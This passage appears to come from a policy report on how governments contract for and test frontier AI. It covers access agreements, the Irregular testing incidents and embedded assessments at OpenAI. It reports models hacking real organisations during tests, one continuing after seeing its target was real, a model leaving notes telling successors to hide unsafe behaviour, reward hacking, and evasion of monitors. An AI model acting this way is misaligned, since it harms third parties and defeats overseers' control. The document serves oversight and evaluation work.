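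This argument works better for autonomous weapons than for surveillance. A manufacturer can rate a crane for ten tonnes without interfering in the builder's business, and Anthropic can similarly decline to vouch for Claude in a task it performs unreliably. The department already tests each new model before using it, so the parties could agree on a test and lift the restriction when a model passes.

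No test would settle the surveillance question, because Anthropic's main concern was that Claude would be too good at surveillance. It argued that AI can assemble scattered, legally available data into detailed profiles of Americans on a scale that existing law did not anticipate. If that is right, the law has a gap, and a company's terms of service are a poor way to fill it because they would protect Americans from surveillance with Claude but not with its competitors.

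So Tillipman's argument undermines the Pentagon's assurance that "any lawful use" is a sufficient limit, since the government interprets the law for itself in secret and a challenge may take years. It also undermines the hope that developers can protect the public through their contracts. She wants Congress and the courts to decide.

Developers could fairly answer that Congress may not act for years, and that a weak limit in the meantime is better than none. The 2026 dispute brought the issue to public attention and led to a surveillance clause that OpenAI's original agreement lacked. A contractual limit can also give legislators wording to improve on. But a supplier that insists on such a limit now risks losing far more than the contract, so the next supplier is less likely to try.

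### Clauses for civilian agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies use, has proposed extending the demand for lawful use to civilian purchases. Its draft clause, as Tillipman describes it, would prohibit AI systems from refusing to produce outputs or analyses because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". The clause was still a proposal when she wrote in March 2026.

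If GSA adopted that wording, the government's lawful use would take priority over the supplier's safeguards. OpenAI's published clauses don't settle which comes first. Most of the disputed refusals would resemble those at the Centers for Disease Control, where scientists asked legitimate questions about subjects that a developer considers dangerous. An agency would often struggle to prove a breach, because a refusal based on policy can look much the same to the user as one caused by a misunderstanding or an inability to do the task. A developer also has good reasons for some general safeguards, such as those against helping to make biological weapons. To comply, it might have to build a separate model for the government.

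Civilian agencies must also follow President Trump's July 2025 executive order on "woke AI", which told agencies to buy only language models that are truthful, acknowledge uncertainty and stay politically neutral. The order bars developers from "intentionally" encoding partisan or ideological judgements in a model's answers unless the user asked for them or can readily see them. Here "intentionally" is part of a limit on the supplier, so the government would have to prove what the developer's staff intended.

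In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to ask suppliers for documents such as an acceptable use policy and a summary of the model's training, risks and test results, and for a way for users to report bad answers. Officials can easily confirm that a supplier has provided these, but it is much harder to establish whether a model is neutral, because people disagree about what a neutral answer to a political question would be. The executive order still requires contracts to make the supplier pay the cost of removing its model if the agency terminates for non-compliance after giving the supplier time to correct the fault.

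Agencies need experienced buyers to negotiate terms like these. GAO reviewed AI purchases at the defence, homeland security and veterans' departments and at GSA, and found that these agencies did not systematically collect lessons from them. A contracting officer who finds a workable clause on testing or data rights may therefore have no regular way to share it, leaving colleagues elsewhere to negotiate the same point again with a supplier that has already negotiated it many times.

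## AI evaluation arranged by governments: state testers and hired evaluators

The Pentagon tests the AI models it buys and can turn down one that fails. Most government testing of AI has the wider purpose of finding out whether a model that millions of people will use could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. For that, a government needs people who know how to test the model, and it needs access before release from a company that may not be selling the government anything.

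Some governments have set up public institutes whose own staff test models under access agreements with developers. These agreements are very different from service contracts, because the government neither pays the developer nor sets performance metrics for it. A government can also hire a private evaluator to do the testing. This raises the same problems as the earlier cases and adds a third party, since the evaluator works for the government but the model belongs to the developer.

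### The American access agreements

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes the memoranda as a framework for giving the institute access to major new models. The memoranda covered access before and after release and were not legally binding, according to Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Team With US Government on Safe AI Testing* reported that the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

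The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It instructed CAISI to make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators and to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. CAISI renegotiated the two existing agreements to fit these instructions. On 5 May 2026 it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the number of companies with agreements to five, not including Meta.

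NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives the fullest public description of the terms. CAISI can test a model before and after its public release. Developers frequently provide versions with reduced or no safeguards, so testers can measure everything a model can do, including what its safeguards would normally block. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and some of the work can happen in classified settings. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

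Government testers can draw on expertise that a private company could not easily assemble. When the American and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model in 2024, specialists from the National Security Agency helped with the cyber tests and others from the National Institutes of Health helped with the biological ones, according to NIST. The two institutes published selected findings, chiefly that o1 performed about as well as the models they compared it with. CAISI has not published a similar report for most of its evaluations, so outsiders cannot tell how often it has found something serious or what the developer then did.

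The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) works in much the same way, and has an agreement with Microsoft similar to the American one, as Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* notes. In May 2025 AISI began testing whether it could get round OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI describes this as continuing work not tied to any one launch. Ongoing testing suits safeguards better than a single check before release, because a developer keeps changing them, and a change that closes one gap can open another.

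Developers do act on some findings. In 2025 CAISI found two security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates websites for its users, and OpenAI reported that it fixed them within one business day. CAISI and OpenAI both wanted the weaknesses fixed, since a company gains nothing from leaving its customers open to attack. A finding that called for a six-month delay would be a harder test of a developer's willingness to act.

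### Declining a test or ignoring the result

A developer breaks no federal law if it refuses to give CAISI access to a model or releases one after a worrying test result. NIST describes the changes that follow from testing as "voluntary product improvements". In terms of incomplete-contract theory, the developer keeps all residual control over its model.

An institute that cannot compel anyone has to make taking part worthwhile. Let V be the value to a developer of the free expert testing, p the chance that the testers find something damaging, L the developer's loss if they do, and R the harm to its reputation if it declines. A developer that cares only about its own interests takes part if

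V + R ≥ pL.

Suppose V is $5 million, R is zero and the institute publishes whatever it finds, so that L is $100 million. Only developers with a p of 5 per cent or less will take part, and those with the most dangerous models will be the first to stay away. If the institute keeps its findings private, L might fall to $20 million and developers with a p of up to 25 per cent will take part, but the public will learn much less. This trade-off probably helps explain why CAISI publishes so little.

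A government can also try to raise R. "Good News and Bad News" (Paul Milgrom, 1981) showed that people may treat a seller's silence as a bad sign if they know the seller could disclose something. If customers and investors began to treat a refusal the same way and R rose to $10 million, developers with a p of up to 15 per cent would accept full publication. NIST announces who has signed, which gives outsiders the information they would need. The effect is weaker if a developer can sign an agreement and then give testers only two days with the model, since few outsiders would know.

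In May 2026 the administration was reportedly discussing an executive order that would make review before release mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. But the cybersecurity testing framework it had finalised by early August was voluntary. Officials also told developers that the planned testing would not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as Hindustan Times' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company during security testing* reported. Testing before release matters most for open-weight models, because a developer can patch or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but cannot recall downloaded copies.

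In the autumn, the White House also reached a voluntary accord with six technology companies, and an executive order required agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump also created a task force that has 120 days to make recommendations. Its subjects include how AI companies report breaches, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. None of these measures requires developers to submit models for testing.

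A state tester isn't paid by the developer, but it depends on the administration. Tom's Hardware reported in May that the centre had no permanent legal standing and that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, had lost the post of director after four days. It also reported that White House officials had been concerned about his ties to Anthropic. The government was then in a dispute with Anthropic over military use. An evaluator in that position may find it awkward to publish favourable findings about one company or unfavourable findings about another.

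### Scale AI and the chemistry benchmark

In February 2025 the American institute announced a partnership with Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers and governments. Scale said it was the first outside evaluator the institute had authorised to assess models.

FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) identifies the arrangement as a cooperative research and development agreement, under which a federal laboratory and a company do research together. This fell short of delegating the government's testing. By law, the laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities but cannot give the partner money. CAISI therefore had no fee to reduce if the work was late or poor, and Scale's reward had to come from elsewhere, such as its reputation or later contracts.

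The partnership's first benchmark, DualChem, appeared on 28 October 2026, 20 months after the announcement. It covers chemistry, a subject the government chose, and consists of 600 questions whose answers could serve a legitimate chemist or someone with harmful intentions. Scale ran it on roughly 30 leading models. A typical model answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67 per cent correctly. When a model identified a possible harmful use for a question, it usually answered anyway.

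Scale describes the benchmark as a way to study how much a model helps a novice, but a score on written questions is only indirect evidence of that help. A novice with a correct answer may still fail in the laboratory, and a model may help a novice through the steps that matter even if its score is mediocre. Measuring the help directly would require a trial in which some novices use the model and others do not.

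The value of the questions also depends on secrecy. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the company withholds the data so that no model has seen it before. Suppose a model can answer half of the 600 questions without having seen them, but a fifth of the questions leak and it learns those answers. Its score would rise by ten percentage points, to 60 per cent, whereas chance would rarely move a score on a test of this length by more than four points. Inspectors at Y-12 faced the same problem when guards received their test in advance.

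Scale has commercial reasons to keep the questions secret, but also reasons to share them, because developers are among its customers and Meta bought 49 per cent of the company in June 2025. A firm nearly half owned by one developer therefore helps the government measure that developer's rivals. There is no sign that these ties affected DualChem, but a purchasing agency would normally want Scale to disclose them and to separate the staff who write the questions from the staff who serve developers. Officials can check both safeguards more easily than they can check 600 chemistry questions for bias.

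Fenkell accepts that the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions. The rule on inherently governmental functions would divide the work in a similar way, as long as officials understand the test well enough to disagree with it. Scale's researchers worked alongside the centre's own staff, which gives those officials a better chance of understanding the test than a finished report from outside would.

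### Buying evaluations in Europe

The European Commission can demand access to a model, which neither the American nor the British institute can do. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission may evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance or investigate a systemic risk, and it may appoint independent experts to do this on its behalf. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer that refuses access. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. That would be an enormous R in the inequality above. However, the power does not provide for routine testing before release, and a model may already be on the market when the Commission intervenes.

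The Commission also needs people to do the work. In July 2025 it published a call for tenders, *Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, worth about €9 million and divided into six lots. Five covered particular risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control over a model;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people;
- wider risks to society.

For each of these, the contractor was to hold workshops on how harm might occur, build evaluation tools, write a reference procedure and reporting template for risk assessment, and keep monitoring the risk. The remaining lot was for software to test AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps.

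An official can accept or reject deliverables such as the workshops, templates and software. It is much harder to judge whether a test for loss of control would catch a model that behaves well only while it is being watched, because nobody has a reliable set of known cases to check the test against. Such a contract can therefore secure an honest attempt at an evaluation more easily than an evaluation that works. Splitting the work into lots at least lets the Commission hire weapons specialists for one subject and psychologists for another, and makes it less dependent on any one firm.

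The British government has used outside evaluators from the start. In 2023 its Frontier AI Taskforce, which later became AISI, brought in the security company Trail of Bits and ARC Evals, the non-profit now known as METR. AISI still runs many of the tests itself, so it can compare outside evaluators' work with its own.

### The failures at Irregular

The most instructive failures so far come from Irregular, a private evaluator that developers had hired. The Tel Aviv firm has roughly 45 employees and tests how well models can hack, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*. It builds a simulated computer network and asks the model to break in. In some of these tests, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google had an unintended live internet connection and broke into real organisations' systems. A government that hired a firm to do such work would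 also have to settle how to contain the models and who is responsible if containment fails.

Nobody appears to have written down what the models were supposed to be able to reach in each test. The companies give different accounts of the cause.

| | Explanation | How the developer learned | Who told the affected organisations | Public statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Misunderstanding" with Irregular; neither side knew | Its own review of transcripts | Anthropic | 30 July |
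| OpenAI | Misconfigured test environment | From Irregular | Not specified | 4 August |
| Meta | Misconfiguration "by Irregular" | From Irregular | Not specified | 5 August |
| Google | Model believed the real sites were part of the exercise | Says it detected the incidents in July | Google "ensured" that they knew | 18 September |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) is the most detailed of these accounts. It says the prompts had told the models they had no internet access. OpenAI (2026) likewise describes tests that Irregular had intended to isolate. Meta blamed Irregular alone, in a statement quoted by Griffin and Metz in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*. Google's head of security engineering stressed that Google's model had stopped by itself, and referred to changes Irregular had since made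 to its testing, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*.

In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular accepts that it left internet access on by accident. It also failed to notice that a made-up company name matched a real web address. In November its chief executive, Dan Lahav, said more plainly that Irregular had not configured the isolation controls for the tests, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). Irregular now plans to document each test's set-up and assumptions with its customers. It argues that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, because real attackers use the internet. If so, a general clause requiring "secure" testing would not be enough, and the client would have to state for each test whether the connection should be open.

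Nobody had properly checked the containment either. Anthropic admits that either company could have tested the connections beforehand or read the records more thoroughly afterwards. Reading records is a poor way to catch this fault. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real system. Someone who read a random 1 per cent of those runs would have had about a 6 per cent chance of seeing any of the six. Trying to reach an outside website from the test machine before the first run would have exposed the open connection. Irregular usually had 48 to 72 hours for an evaluation involving at least thousands of simulations, which may have left little time for such checks.

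The discovery was partly luck. Anthropic began its review only because OpenAI had disclosed a separate attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The first two victims Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. Anthropic's search also missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which it found in August while gathering records for METR to examine.

### Who told the victims and the public

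Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations it then knew about on 27 July, four days after starting its review, though it took longer to reach one of them. OpenAI wrote that affected third parties "were notified" but did not say who notified them. Irregular says it made sure the affected parties knew. An organisation whose data a model has copied needs that warning quickly, and with three companies involved, each might assume that another had sent it.

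Irregular told the developers about the problem in late July, but the public had to wait longer. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 7 August the company declined to say whether the problem had affected clients other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Google confirmed its case six weeks later, after a report in The Wall Street Journal, according to The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test*. Irregular says it held back its own report until all the relevant customers had commented.

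Security firms often have good reason to delay disclosure, because early publicity can draw attackers to an unfixed weakness. That reason was weak here, since Irregular was already saying in early August that it had no open issues. The delay fits the incentive that Gujarat's auditors had under the old system. Irregular gets its income from a handful of developers, and it would risk future work by being the first to announce one of their failures.

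Irregular also says that the disclosures all concern one underlying issue from a single test scenario. This does not fit well with Anthropic's account, which describes three incidents in three different scenarios. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". The count matters for a contract because penalties and reporting duties usually apply to each incident.

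### Who answers for the harm

*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) treats the affair as a failure to manage a supplier, not as evidence about the models. Anthropic at first took a similar view, but later concluded that its models had played down evidence that they were on the real internet and had pursued their task recklessly. One of them kept attacking after it recognised that its target was real. Google does not consider its model's behaviour misaligned.

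Blame is difficult to assign because both explanations can be true. A sealed environment would have prevented the break-ins, and so would a model that stopped as soon as it saw signs of a real target. Each company can point to the other's contribution, much as the two contractors at Y-12 could. Anthropic said it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible. That is a sensible way to run an investigation, but it does not give the organisations its models attacked a right to compensation.

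Irregular probably could not pay for a very large loss. It has raised about $80 million from investors and has said only that its annual revenue is in the millions of dollars. A government that hired such a firm would have to require insurance, make the developer liable as well, or accept the risk itself.

Developers have since tightened their own terms. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to certain practices. The evaluator must verify before every evaluation that the test environment is isolated. It must also confirm that the task has a solution, because a model given an impossible task is more likely to look for a solution elsewhere. The prompt must state which systems are off limits, and a monitor must watch each run and end it if the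 model goes out of bounds. Most of these duties leave a record that an auditor could inspect, but the evaluator owes them to Anthropic, so a government or a victim could not enforce them.

### A state tester's own incident

Public employees made a related mistake in the same month. AISI ran hacking tests with the internet connection deliberately on and some safeguards off. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions involving real people, accounts or services, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The prompt listed the systems that the models could attack but did not explain how they could use the internet, an omission that AISI considers a possible contributing cause.

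Direct government testing therefore does not guarantee containment. AISI did find the problem much faster than Irregular. According to OpenAI, the tests began on 25 July, and AISI's security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July. AISI contained the activity within about an hour. The comparison somewhat favours AISI, because it knew the connection was open and had reason to watch the traffic, whereas Irregular believed there was none.

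AISI reported its findings to OpenAI on 3 August and published them the next day. It also worked with GitHub, the software-hosting site where much of the activity took place, to remove what the models had left behind and warn the users the models had contacted. AISI had no client, so it did not have to wait for a client's statement. A government could give a hired evaluator some of the same freedom by writing into the contract a deadline for warning victims and a right to publish without the developer's consent.

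## Outside assessors inside AI developers: the agreements of late 2026

Evaluators who test a finished model from outside can measure what it does, but they cannot see how the developer trained it, how staff use it before release or how well the developer monitors it. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in one of OpenAI's internal tests. In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside the developer, usually in its offices, with access to some of its internal systems, staff and documents.

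Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that external testing should start well before release. A model that pursues aims its developer did not intend could do harm inside the company, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can test through the finished model. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than usual during it.

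OpenAI has seen something close to such tampering. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes advising future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

### From the September pledges to the November agreements

Evaluators had tried working inside AI developers twice before any chief executive made a pledge. In March 2026, METR, a non-profit evaluator, sent one employee to Anthropic for three weeks (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). The employee tried to get past some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents, and found several weaknesses the company had not known about.

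After the Hugging Face attack, researchers from two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what its agents had done. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI at first gave them only two days. The researchers could not query the model involved, and they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

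On 12 September Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. The same day, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. Ten days later OpenAI published four areas it wanted outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. One principle was time to fix problems before the findings are published, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026).

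On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's explanation that the assessments support its commitments under the accord, "where we agreed to independent assessments of our safety controls". ITPro reads this as an admission that political pressure forced OpenAI to act, which is more than the quoted sentence supports. OpenAI was certainly under pressure, since California had just sued it over what the state's attorney general described as 80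 incidents showing a "loss of control".

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that OpenAI cited the accord but did not mention Altman's pledge. As OpenAI describes it, the accord requires much less than the pledge. A company could satisfy it by letting outsiders assess a few safety controls, whereas an assessor with an employee's access could investigate matters the company had not considered or did not want examined.

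### What each organisation will assess

| | Subject | Material OpenAI provides | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' controls | Code, training data and records, intermediate versions of models | Only agreed claims, models and periods |
| METR | Misbehaviour in one large training run, and possibly OpenAI's monitoring | Intermediate versions, training and test records, monitoring records | One run; monitoring assessment not yet settled |
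| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own safety tests after training are adequate | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts, safety documents | No published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Internal models and systems, which it studies with its own platform | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo has the most clearly defined task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a team of six that will work within OpenAI for four months. It will assess four claims:

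- training did not give models a reason to subvert OpenAI's controls;
- demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Stating the questions as claims shows what would count against OpenAI. One genuine attempt would disprove the claim about internal use, but no realistic search could prove it. Suppose Apollo examines n randomly chosen sessions and finds no attempt. If a fraction f of all sessions contained one, the chance of finding none would be (1 − f)ⁿ, which is about 5 per cent when f equals 3/n. Apollo could therefore say only, with 95 per cent confidence, that f is below 3/n.

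If n is 30,000, attempts could still occur in 1 session in 10,000, so a company that ran ten million sessions over the period could have had 1,000 attempts. The calculation also assumes that the reviewers recognise every attempt they see and that OpenAI lets them sample from all its internal use. Apollo's access covers only the models and periods it has agreed with OpenAI, so a clean result would not apply to other models or periods.

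METR has a narrower subject but more freedom in how it works. It will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and within that run it will set its own priorities and design its own experiments. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good results, and the model can learn to get high scores from its grader at the user's expense. Apollo and OpenAI found earlier that models increasingly did this as training went on.

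OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is less than METR proposed in October. A further assessment would test whether OpenAI's monitors recognise dangerous behaviour, but its scope was still under discussion in mid-November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026).

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the non-profit research lab Transluce, describes a six-week pilot starting in early December. Transluce's staff will review how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task without doing what its designers wanted. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot in early 2027 with a broader assessment, which Infobae reports will cover how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model is ready for release.

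Goodfire is closer to an ordinary supplier. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs and will publish some of what it learns, but it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but a firm that helps to repair a training run is badly placed to judge for the public whether the repair worked.

### Access to records and people

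Apollo may see relevant code and data, and the results of training runs, including the rewards and any available record of the model's reasoning. OpenAI may withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible or poses security risks, or to protect intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

That promise concerns OpenAI's reasons, which Apollo cannot observe. An embarrassing result may involve a new training method that is a valuable secret. If OpenAI withheld the result as intellectual property, Apollo could hardly prove that OpenAI had another motive. The Pentagon's promise not to use OpenAI's system "intentionally" for domestic surveillance has the same weakness.

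Transluce negotiated terms that are easier to check. It can ask for more access at any time, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Readers will know which questions Transluce could not answer, but not why OpenAI refused access.

OpenAI must also approve the Transluce staff who take part, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Apollo's team may speak only to employees OpenAI has authorised, though the team can suggest names. If any other employee approaches the team, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

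Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told the broadcaster that only two of the four assessors seem to have permission to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages on Slack. She values conversations with employees because "they help you find your blind spots".

Suppose five of 500 employees know about a fault, and OpenAI authorises 40 of the 500 to speak to assessors. If it chose the 40 at random, they would have a 34 per cent chance of including at least one of the five. The chance would be lower if managers preferred people who speak well of the company. An employee who knows about the fault could approach the assessors herself, but she may keep quiet if she expects them to tell OpenAI.

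### Payment and conflicts of interest

Transluce and its staff are not accepting payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI will cover the computing costs and provide devices and a temporary workspace. Declining payment is a sensible precaution, given how much more accurate Gujarat's pollution auditors became under a system that included central payment and random assignment.

Working without a fee removes only part of the problem. OpenAI still selected Transluce, approves its staff and will help decide how much access it gets in 2027. In the inequality for honest auditing, qF ≥ g, g should include the value of being invited back as well as fees. A pollution auditor who loses one factory can look for another, but an organisation that studies the most advanced models needs the goodwill of a handful of companies. Evaluators that work without a fee also need other funding, which will limit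 how many can do it.

The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Charnock and colleagues suggest contractual cooling-off periods to protect a developer's secrets, since an assessor might otherwise take what she has learned to a competitor. Barring assessors from joining the developer would also protect the assessment, because an assessor who hopes for a job there has a reason to be lenient.

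Goodfire's case shows why disclosure should cover more than fees. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. Turning down that much money is some evidence of independence, but readers of Goodfire's findings about OpenAI should still know that OpenAI recently considered buying it.

### What the assessors may publish

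Apollo plans one report on the incentives that training creates, and another on testing, internal use and the chances of detection. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

Under a separate rule, Apollo cannot publish what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule prevents an assessor from presenting one employee's misunderstanding as a company fact, but it also lets OpenAI block an accurate statement it would rather not confirm. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

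How much readers can infer from a refusal depends on how often OpenAI refuses for innocent reasons. Suppose a reader thinks that 20 per cent of the statements Apollo submits would damage OpenAI, and that OpenAI attests to 90 per cent of the harmless ones but only 30 per cent of the damaging ones. The probability that a refused statement is damaging is

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1),

or about 64 per cent. If cautious lawyers also refused half of the harmless statements, the figure would fall to 26 per cent, and a refusal would reveal very little. Apollo's right will therefore be worth most if OpenAI attests readily to routine facts.

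Transluce has editorial control over its report, but must give OpenAI an advance copy and consider similar redactions. It has also agreed not to publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although its access will include at least one. If Transluce found that one of OpenAI's tests detects deception in released models but misses it in an internal one, the public would learn only about the success, even though the failure is the better guide to what OpenAI may release next.

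The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. The committee also hears disputes, which Transluce takes first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the committee. If that fails, Transluce can go directly to the committee. This lets an assessor take a dispute beyond the managers whose work it has criticised. But the committee is part of the foundation's own board, and a finding it keeps confidential will not reach a regulator or the public.

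Charnock and colleagues recommend a similar route at first, but they would eventually have serious problems go to a government body if other mechanisms had failed to fix them. They also want the developer to publish which recommendations it will adopt and report on its progress. Without such reporting, OpenAI could meet every term of these agreements and still make no changes.

### The dispute over "employee-like" access

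Critics rightly say that the agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. Transluce itself acknowledges that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. In late September Apollo called for access equivalent to an employee's, but seven weeks later it announced narrower terms, which it described as an ambitious first step.

OpenAI answers that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving "deep access" to the tools and models that matter most for checking key safety claims.

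No law required OpenAI to admit anyone, and a company also has good reasons to start cautiously. An outsider with an engineer's permissions could see plans worth billions of dollars to a competitor and, if careless, could expose them to hackers.

Mother Jones goes further than most critics and argues that an investigation cannot be truly independent if OpenAI decides much of what it covers. Its publisher is suing OpenAI, but readers can check most of its examples because they come from the announcements. The argument is strongest where OpenAI controls whom assessors meet, and weaker for METR's work on the large training run, where METR chooses what to look for. METR's three weeks at Anthropic also showed that a limited assessment can find real faults.

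The term "employee-like" was also too vague to enforce, because a receptionist and a senior researcher have very different access. METR proposed in October that outside experimenters should ideally have the same code and infrastructure access as an employee who studies similar questions. Charnock and colleagues use nearly the same comparison and offer senior alignment researchers as an alternative. A contract could name such a post and require OpenAI to give assessors the same permissions, apart from listed exceptions. An auditor could then compare the two sets of permissions in an afternoon.

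The agreements are also short. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every quarter, because developers often change their models and safeguards. A six-week pilot might end just before OpenAI replaces the tests that Transluce has reviewed. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (September 2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions.

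Doubts about OpenAI's intentions grew after it dismissed three safety employees. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. The three said afterwards that they worried OpenAI was retreating from its promise. Korbak called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

OpenAI's public reply was about the programme, which it presented as a start it intends to build on. Boise State Public Radio's report gives no reason for the dismissals, and Korbak's role alone does not establish that OpenAI fired him for his contact with evaluators. Whatever the reason, employees who see a colleague lose his job after working closely with outsiders may say less to the next assessor.

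California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, forbids developers to retaliate against certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people in the company with authority over the matter. The law does not list outside assessors among the recipients of such reports.

### Private regulators with a government licence

An assessor whose access depends on a developer's goodwill can lose that access at any time. One way to change this is to make outside oversight compulsory but let private organisations provide it, as Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in "Regulatory Markets" (2023). Anthropic would be among the companies regulated under the proposal.

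In their scheme, the government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum acceptable level of some risk, and licenses private regulators that show they can achieve them. Each AI company must buy the services of a licensed regulator but may choose which one. The regulator writes the detailed rules and decides how to check compliance. The government supervises the regulators and can withdraw a regulator's licence if it fails to achieve the outcomes.

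Lawyers in England and Wales work under a somewhat similar system. A public body, the Legal Services Board, oversees several approved regulators, and some firms can choose among them.

Hadfield and Clark want private regulators to compete because governments lack the expertise and speed to regulate AI in detail. Private regulators could pay for specialists, try new methods and operate in many countries. Companies would give their business to a regulator that achieved the required safety at lower cost.

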